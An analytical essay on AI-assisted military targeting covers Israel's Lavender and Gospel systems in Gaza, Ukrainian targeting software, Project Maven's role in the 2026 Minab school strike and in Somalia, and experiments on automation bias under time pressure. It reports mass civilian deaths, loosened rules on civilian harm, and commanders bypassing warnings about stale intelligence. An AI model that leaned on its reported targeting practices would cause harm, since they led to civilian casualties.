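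Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview about a paper on Lavender, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock describes this threshold as a setting that users can change. A senior officer told +972 that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure therefore depends partly on policy.

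The best-known claim about the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said that Israel had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". As *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out, he was comparing rates of production, not of strikes. The increase is 730-fold when annualised, but that compares a quiet year with a day of war. Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to find at 50 a year. In December 2022 Kochavi gave a much smaller ratio, quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, when he said that the military now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year.

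### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this reporting. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. In a June 2024 explanation, it said that the Gospel points analysts towards possible targets, and that analysts must independently investigate each one and an authorised officer must approve it. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

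In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) argues that the two accounts are compatible, because the military describes how the tools are meant to work and the sources describe how people used them in the first weeks of the war. Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that anonymous sources may be biased or poorly informed. The objection is fair, since +972's articles rely on seven sources for the Gospel and six for Lavender.

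A later New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on a much broader base of interviews, with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that the way officers checked targets varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

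### Three changes after 7 October

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Three changes followed within weeks.

The rules on civilian harm changed first. At 1 p.m. that day, Kingsley reports, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. A second order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, and the leadership removed that limit two days later. The military acknowledges that it changed its rules, and a senior officer said the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat.

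Pressure for new targets grew as the air force used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day. One of +972's sources recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that staff attacked people with lower scores on days when there weren't enough targets.

The military also relied more on software. Two people quoted in a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, said the Gospel refilled the bank with hundreds of targets, which let the campaign continue without a break. +972's sources said the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. That check provides little evidence of the accuracy of the longer lists produced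 with a lower threshold, since people with lower scores look less like known militants.

+972's sources say the army relied on software because of its targeting policy. It first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, and then concluded that it could not find tens of thousands of people by hand.

### The tools with the old rules, and the new rules without the tools

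+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* lists the number of targets Israel struck in each of its major operations in Gaza. Dividing each number by the length of the operation gives a rough daily rate.

| Operation | Targets struck per day | AI-based target directorate | Rules on civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09, 22 days | 155 | No | Old |
| 2012, 8 days | 188 | No | Old |
| 2014, 51 days | 103 to 122 | No | Old |
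| 2021, 11 days | 136 | Yes | Old |
| 2023, first 35 days | 429 | Yes | Loosened |

The 2021 war comes closest to testing the tools under the old rules. Its strike rate was higher than in 2014 but lower than in 2008–09 and 2012, so the tools made no clear difference. That supports the enabler account. But the war was short and had limited aims, so commanders may not have wanted a higher rate. Intelligence sources also told +972 that the air force had no targets of military value left after ten days, although Kochavi described 100 new targets a day. Either his figure was too high or many of the new targets weren't worth striking.

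There is no example of a war fought under the new rules without the AI tools, so the strike rate in that case has to be estimated. The Israeli military said it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day. Elliott cites a higher official count of 3,600 in 100 hours. Over the next 30 days the average was about 410 a day. The rate was therefore highest before the army approved wholesale use of Lavender, while the air force was still working through its existing bank of targets. After that, AI seems to have done more to keep the rate from collapsing than to raise it.

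How soon the strike rate would have collapsed depends on the size of the target bank. If 100 to 200 strikes a day used up the worthwhile targets in ten days in 2021, the supply then was about 1,000 to 2,000. At 429 strikes a day, 2,000 targets would last less than five days. The 2023 bank was probably larger, and a RUSI analyst told Arab News that Israel had built a database of tens of thousands of targets. That figure is hard to reconcile with the officers' statements that much of the list was gone within days, unless most entries still needed vetting.

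Commanders could also have found more to bomb without AI by accepting weaker evidence or less important targets. Half of the targets in the first five days were what the military calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. A former intelligence official told +972 that anyone who wanted to could turn a high-rise into a target, because every building in Gaza had some link to Hamas. Another source said that officers sometimes bombed based on a rough phone location to save the time needed to get a more precise one.

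A more recent +972 report suggests that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, would have accepted this. When the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Netanyahu reportedly asked why it wasn't 5,000 and said he didn't care about targets. The account deserves some caution because it comes by way of TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, an openly hostile article from Turkey's state broadcaster.

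Under the new rules but without AI, the first week would probably have looked much the same. The following month would have had fewer strikes, or a similar number based on worse evidence. Even the estimate for the first week is uncertain, because the directorate had been using AI to fill the target bank since 2019.

The evidence is better on what happens when the tools stay in use and the rules change. One officer told +972 that the limit for strikes on junior militants fell from 15 civilians to five after the first week, which made attacking "really difficult", and that commanders then raised it again. On 5 November the leadership began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in most strikes on low-ranking fighters. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total had reached 22,000 targets by mid-December. Excluding the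 week-long truce, the average after 10 November was about 260 a day, down from 429. But bombs were also running short, and one source told +972 that the army had stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon.

The best support for the driver account comes from an officer who told +972 that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The system, Where's Daddy?, alerts staff when a marked person comes home. He could hardly have tracked that many people by hand. But his superiors wanted more strikes, so the feedback account fits at least as well.

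### Twenty seconds

The same article gives the best-known figure for review time. An officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, just long enough to check that the target was a man. This was the step at which someone could have noticed that the man was not a militant. The review also included a separate, later check on expected civilian deaths.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each check took an hour, 300 officers working 12-hour shifts would finish in a little over ten days. The military had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, although many had other work and a good check soon goes out of date. Even so, the length of the list did not require 20-second checks. The time pressure came largely from a choice, which one source defended by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's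 time.

Elliott makes a similar argument about lawyers. He estimates that in the first week about ten were available at any time to review 36 targets an hour, and he thinks diligent review at that pace is implausible. His figures give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, which is tight but much longer than 20 seconds. Cox also points out that lawyers don't have to review every file.

The high volume of attacks delayed some individual strikes. Eight officers told Kingsley that it often left hours between the estimate of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

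The estimates were often crude. To save time, officers commonly assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged from phone use. On 16 November the military struck a house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City while aiming for a tunnel. Officers using this method would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside. According to two surviving brothers, there were 52, and at least 42 of them died. Tracing residents' phones could take more than an hour, and even that might have failed here because the phone network had gone down several hours earlier.

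### Ukraine's shared maps and artillery apps

In Ukraine, much of the time pressure comes from the fighting itself. A Russian vehicle may drive off before a shell arrives, and a Ukrainian gun that stays in place after firing may come under fire. Ukrainian developers began shortening the time between sighting a target and firing at it well before the current interest in military AI.

The volunteer group Army SOS created the application Kropyva in 2014. A soldier who spots a target enters its coordinates on an Android tablet, and the application sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps calculate how to aim. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta, another Ukrainian system, collects enemy positions from satellite, radio and internet sources and shares them in real time. Journalists have compared both systems to Uber, which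 also sends a request directly to someone nearby who can meet it.

Neither task requires AI. A program only has to compare distances to find the nearest battery, and gunners calculated trajectories from printed tables long before they had computers. Most of the time saved comes from removing the steps where one person reads coordinates over a radio and another writes them down. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some experts call such systems "traditional software", but also that outsiders cannot be sure which techniques the systems use.

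Delta, which the defence ministry developed with NATO partners, does something similar for commanders. It puts reports from many sources on one live map, which commanders use with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Here too, the speed comes from connecting units, because a drone crew's sighting can reach a neighbouring unit without first going up one chain of command and down another.

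AI has a clearer role in Griselda, which processes information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked Russian databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote in 2023 that people receive information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. He gave no earlier time for comparison. Eliminating this delay would let a gun fire at most 28 seconds sooner. The figure excludes the time needed to confirm the target, aim the gun and fire, and a shell can spend about a minute in the air at long range.

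Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, has said that its software is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. One Palantir tool, MetaConstellation, combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and lets users ask to see a given place at a given time. Karp's claim and the figure for Kropyva could both be true if Palantir's software finds many of the targets and Kropyva passes them to the guns. In that case, no single product would account for the speed of the whole process.

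### Video analysis, drones and the final decision

Ukrainian and foreign companies are also building AI models that find Russian equipment and troops. Some search drone footage and soldiers' social media posts for units that seem short of supplies or morale. This helps a commander choose where to attack, which is closer to what Boyd called orientation than to speed. Nadibaidze and colleagues found little detailed public information in 2024 about how either army used AI for decision support, and give no timings for video analysis.

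Drones with AI guidance speed up a different part of the kill chain. If a pilot picks a target and software steers the drone through the last stretch, the drone can still hit the target when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The main gain is accuracy. A crew that needs two drones per target instead of five will destroy more targets in a day, even if choosing each one takes just as long.

In the Ukrainian systems that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, software supplies the information and commanders decide whether to strike. One practical reason to keep a person involved is that both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and guns, so a vision model that correctly recognises a tank may still not identify which side it belongs to. A person can check the map of friendly positions or call the unit nearby. Russia's Bylina system reportedly chooses how to jam enemy radars and radios without necessarily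 involving an operator, but an army can reverse a jamming mistake more easily than a mistaken strike.

Ukraine could provide the clearer test of AI's effect on speed, because its gunners had Kropyva for years before Griselda arrived. Records of the time from sighting to firing, before and after a unit began using Griselda, would show how much speed the AI added to an existing network. In Gaza, the loosened rules and the AI tools were both present from the first day of the war, so their effects would be hard to separate even with complete strike records. The most useful Israeli records would cover the days when commanders changed the civilian limit or the Lavender threshold and little else changed.

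## Inquiries into civilian deaths: Minab and Somalia

Investigators who work back from a single strike can find out which checks staff skipped and why, whereas strike totals don't show how carefully staff checked any one target. The most detailed inquiry of this kind concerns a US strike on a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Those figures come from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

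The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) cites members of Congress who said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The elections have passed with no sign of a release.

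Most of what follows therefore depends on anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the investigation and to more than two dozen others. CNN relied on three sources for its main findings. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### From military compound to school

The error was years old by the time the war began.

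| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and a Revolutionary Guard base share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2016–17 | Walls and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
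| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the school yard | Satellite images |
| Late February 2026 | An order for an overwhelming assault shortens the time for finalising targets | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Senior commanders approve targets despite warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed officials |

The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the analyst's note never reached that database or the people making decisions. Maven's many data sources did not help because the note was stored elsewhere.

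Targeting staff also used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already showed the pitch and the markings. The military's images may have been too coarse to show these details, or someone who expected to see a naval base may have mistaken the school for part of one.

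### The warnings and the officers who bypassed them

In the days before the war, analysts rushed to update records on thousands of possible targets. They started with the targets they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and had updated most of those records before the bombing began, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting. Fixed sites had lower priority, and many of their records, including the one for the base beside the school, relied on information more than ten years old.

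Checking mobile targets first made some sense, because a launcher's old location is useless once it moves, and a launcher that survives can kill American troops. But fixed buildings are the easiest targets to postpone. Commanders could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list and struck them later in the week, though they would have lost surprise there.

Two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, MARS, carried warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed re-vetting. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes MARS as AI-powered. A senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could be added to the target list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings, and two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency".

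Central Command thus already required a second look by someone senior, the kind of safeguard a ministry might add to slow down a fast system. It failed because the officers who could waive it were in a hurry too. Senior Pentagon officials had also pushed subordinates to supply targets quickly, both just before the war and for weeks afterwards, according to a Chinese state news agency's summary of the CNN report, 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

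Re-vetting every record may have been feasible. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 records needed three hours each, 25 analysts working 12 hours a day would have finished in 30 days, about as long as the United States spent moving forces into the region. The real backlog may have been worse, but the shortage of time still depended partly on when the work started and how many people did it.

Bloomberg's sources also describe this hurry, and they attribute it to the administration's demand in the last days of February for an assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. This shortened the time for finalising targets. Nothing about the building in Minab required a decision that week, so the time pressure was induced.

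### What Maven did with the record

According to Bloomberg's sources, the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was later among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

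Describing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" that lacked adequate human supervision. Later reporting suggests a narrower role for the software. People had labelled the site a military facility long before Maven existed. The software may have helped move it up the list, but no published account explains who or what recommended it as a target for the first day.

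The investigators reportedly also found that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than is specified in the contract.

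This would be a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. A reviewer who believes the software has already checked the age of the intelligence has less reason to check it.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile, however. If the databases already carried warnings, nobody should have needed Maven to produce its own. Senior commanders may have seen the warnings while Maven did not display them to the staff who reviewed targets in it. In that case, a change to the software could have helped those staff. If everyone could see the warnings, the remedy is to change the orders and the rules on who may override a flag. Maven's logs could probably show whether those staff could see the warnings.

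### The legal duty to verify

The laws of war set no minimum time for checking a target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If they are in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

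"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. A platoon under fire can check less than a headquarters planning a war, so the duty requires more checking when there is more time. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that haste over pre-planned targets is different from haste in combat, "especially when the operations are launched by choice".

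In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission did not excuse the United States on the grounds that haste had made checks unfeasible. The obligation would mean very little if a government could avoid it by ordering its staff to hurry. The mission also saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, that of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report isn't binding.

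The satellite images are the best evidence that verification was feasible, because they were commercially available and some had been for years. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* reports that Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision to go ahead on decade-old intelligence "inexcusable".

### Who or what was at fault

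In March 2026 officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's article for Semafor likewise blames people rather than AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a similar argument, blaming a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. Much of the evidence supports this view. People left the old label in place, stored the correction where it had no effect, and approved the target despite the warnings. NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that an outdated record can pass several reviews without any AI.

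Kevin Baker, whose history of American targeting runs from Vietnam to Iran, thinks that blaming a database error does not explain why nobody caught it. He argues that the military has spent decades removing people from the targeting process to speed it up, including people who might have questioned a target. He sees Maven as a late step in this long reorganisation and thinks that debating whether the AI malfunctioned misses the point.

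The Pentagon had removed one group of people who might have asked questions. In 2022, a year after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, it adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources weren't sure that one would have raised doubts about the school.

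These cuts fit Baker's description but not his timescale. The Pentagon added checks between 2022 and 2024, while it was expanding its use of Maven, and a new government then removed them. That looks more like a political choice than the end of a long trend. Baker's claim that fewer people means fewer chances to catch an error is plausible, though large staffs also missed errors in Belgrade and in the fifty failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003.

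One can accept that people made the original error and still blame AI for speeding up action on it. A planner who spent an hour working out why a naval base mattered might have opened a recent image and noticed the playground. When software does that work in minutes, nobody has a reason to open the image. However, there is no direct evidence that a planner would have looked. The label had gone uncorrected for about nine years after the walls went up, and many people could have missed the error in that time.

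The disagreement is mostly about which single change would have saved the school. Correcting the database almost certainly would have. Heeding the warnings probably would have, because anyone who re-vetted the site with a recent image could have seen the yard in use. Keeping the ten-person team might have, if someone had assigned it to this target. Removing Maven might also have saved the school, if staff had then produced a shorter list or looked at each site by hand, but this is the most speculative of the four.

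### Testing the four accounts

The bypassed warnings at Minab count against a simple version of the driver account, in which software makes people move faster than they want to. The software warnings gave people a reason to slow down, but they chose to continue. If the reporting is right, the pace came from an order for a large opening assault and from superiors who wanted targets quickly. This fits the enabler account well, since Maven made it possible to prepare a long target list in a short time, and the orders determined how commanders used that capacity.

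The driver account can still explain part of the sequence. Maven made lists faster to prepare, but apparently didn't speed up the re-vetting of old records, which analysts still had to do. Verification then becomes the bottleneck, and an officer must either hold up the list or let unverified targets through. The choice is still the officer's, but Maven makes it more frequent and the delay more noticeable.

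The warnings may also have been easy to ignore because there were so many. If most fixed sites carried the same flag, a commander could not use it to tell the school from hundreds of real bases with equally old files. A warning that the record was old and that the site now had a football pitch would have been stronger, and someone in the US government had written down something close to that in 2019.

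Leaders may have asked for so many targets because they knew Maven could supply them, as the feedback account predicts, but nobody quoted by CNN or Bloomberg describes such reasoning. A government that wanted to paralyse Iran on the first day would have wanted a long list of targets even without Maven.

### Using AI to check targets again

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

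An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target files are wrong, and a tool flags nine of those along with 50 correct ones. At three hours per file, analysts could check the 59 flagged files in 177 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 3,000 hours. A commander would also find it harder to dismiss 59 specific doubts than a general notice that everything is old. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record.

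Staff who trust the tool may stop checking files it hasn't flagged, and so miss errors that the tool has also missed. Some staff reportedly made this mistake before Minab, when they relied on a check that the tool did not do. Maven also can't correct the military's official databases, so an error can remain there after the software has flagged it. A senior officer who bypassed one warning to save time could also bypass a later one.

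How well AI can recognise a school is also uncertain. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports a test by the research institute Vals AI, which gave general-purpose models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or list military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building as a target in 69 percent of the standard runs, although results varied widely between developers. Maven's checking tool is a different system that can also draw on maps and other records, but the test suggests that a model can repeat the original mistake of treating a building beside a base as part of it.

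Central Command made its changes without lessons from the in-depth review of all imagery and intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always conducts after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the review by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers who were still choosing targets. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace the review. The official also said the delay reflected failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

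### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Minab is a single, extreme case. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has looked for a pattern across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the study's figures, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces and the minimum number of civilians killed.

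| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If the average strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

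The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk had not changed. The figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall in risk to a doubling. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm.

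The US government also changed its rules shortly before the software arrived. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the government loosened that standard. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could explain both more strikes and a higher risk in each one, even if AI contributed nothing.

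It is unclear how much anyone used the software. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that operators in Somalia found the early version useless and disconnected it. If it stayed off for much of the two years, the comparison is largely between two sets of rules. Manson also reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure may not apply to Somalia, where Maven's developers had collected their first training footage.

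A before-and-after comparison shows that the number of strikes clearly changed, but it can't separate two causes that arrived within the same year. Airwars could learn somewhat more by dividing the period in three. Strikes after the rules changed but before Maven arrived would show the effect of the new rules without AI, although there may be too few to say much about civilian harm. A country where the rules loosened but Maven never arrived would be a useful control.

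Records of which strikes involved AI would be even more useful. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Airwars reports that the US military says it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific strikes. In 2024, however, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for a series of strikes that included sites in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

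Manson's book revealed another case that fits the driver account better than anything in the Somali totals. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven could not identify the people inside the vehicle, and the commander may have had only moments to decide. Without the detection, he would probably not have attacked that vehicle, so the software seems to have added a strike with no change in orders.

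## Experiments on human judgment with machine advice and little time

Inquiries like the one into Minab can reveal which check the staff skipped, but not how often people catch a machine's mistakes or whether more time would help. Experiments can measure both, because researchers know the right answer and control the machine's advice and the time available.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, states as fact that automation bias and short decision windows turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues more cautiously that shorter cycles leave less opportunity to deliberate, long target lists make careful review harder, and authoritative-looking output encourages people to defer to it. Witnesses raised the same worry in Congress in September, according to Oliverio's *AI military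 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Four premises

The argument that speed erodes deliberation needs four premises:

1. AI-supported decision cycles leave people less time for each decision.
2. People with less time check a machine's advice less.
3. Less checking lets through more serious errors.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost checks.

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives an example in which all four would hold. A fighter pilot supervises drones whose software rapidly lists targets, and in the rush the pilot fails to notice that one of the targets is a civilian aircraft.

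Experiments can test whether people check machine advice less when hurried, and count the errors they miss. They can also test whether a different screen design restores the lost checks, but can hardly test whether months of planning would. They can't test whether AI leaves people less time, because the researcher sets the time limit. In a real military staff, the time available depends on how many targets the commander asks for.

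The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. If officers mostly distrust the software, they are less likely to approve its advice without checking it, but they may ignore a correct warning.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet decided whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile by comparing their wings, wing tips and tails with a guide. In most trials, the cadet then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

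The cadets' results are compared with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. They found that over-reliance on AI didn't simply decline with knowledge. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were better calibrated.

On the easier problems, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

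Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice problems right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which strengthens the case for training, though they acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

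Cadets cared more about an adviser's test record than about whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when testing was incomplete. This is sensible, but it means a vendor's description of its testing can affect how closely officers check the output.

The reported rate of algorithm aversion was much higher, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these figures are probably inflated. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier problems on which they received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cases where the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. If cadets were right at first 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, this would explain about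 200 of their 229 apparent rejections. The other 30 or so would still mean that cadets refused about half of the AI's useful corrections. Distrust was therefore common, but the raw counts, which make it 11 times as common as automation bias, probably overstate the difference.

The study doesn't show whether more time would have helped. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds per problem, but the researchers varied the difficulty by combining these time limits with obscured images, and they report no separate effect of time. They also couldn't test for the mistake some Central Command staff reportedly made before Minab, which was to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

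### Overtrust without a deadline

Civilians deferred to AI far more often in the two drone-strike simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 135 participants in the first study and 423 in the second saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they thought it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random half the time.

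When the machine disagreed with them, participants reversed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the first study and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first study and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. A humanlike manner made little difference, since people still reversed their answers 65 percent of the time when the disagreement appeared only in a text box.

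Participants could take as long as they liked, so people can over-trust a machine even without time pressure. But extra time helped little in this task, because nobody could look at the symbol again. The cadets had the guide in front of them, which may partly explain why they were harder to mislead. An analyst with doubts about a real target can often check further by requesting a new image or calling a colleague.

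The participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. They were only moderately sure of their first answers, and although the robot warned them that it was fallible, nobody told them how often it was wrong.

### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, found no automation bias in a larger study of military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap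 was widest when a strike was likely to harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

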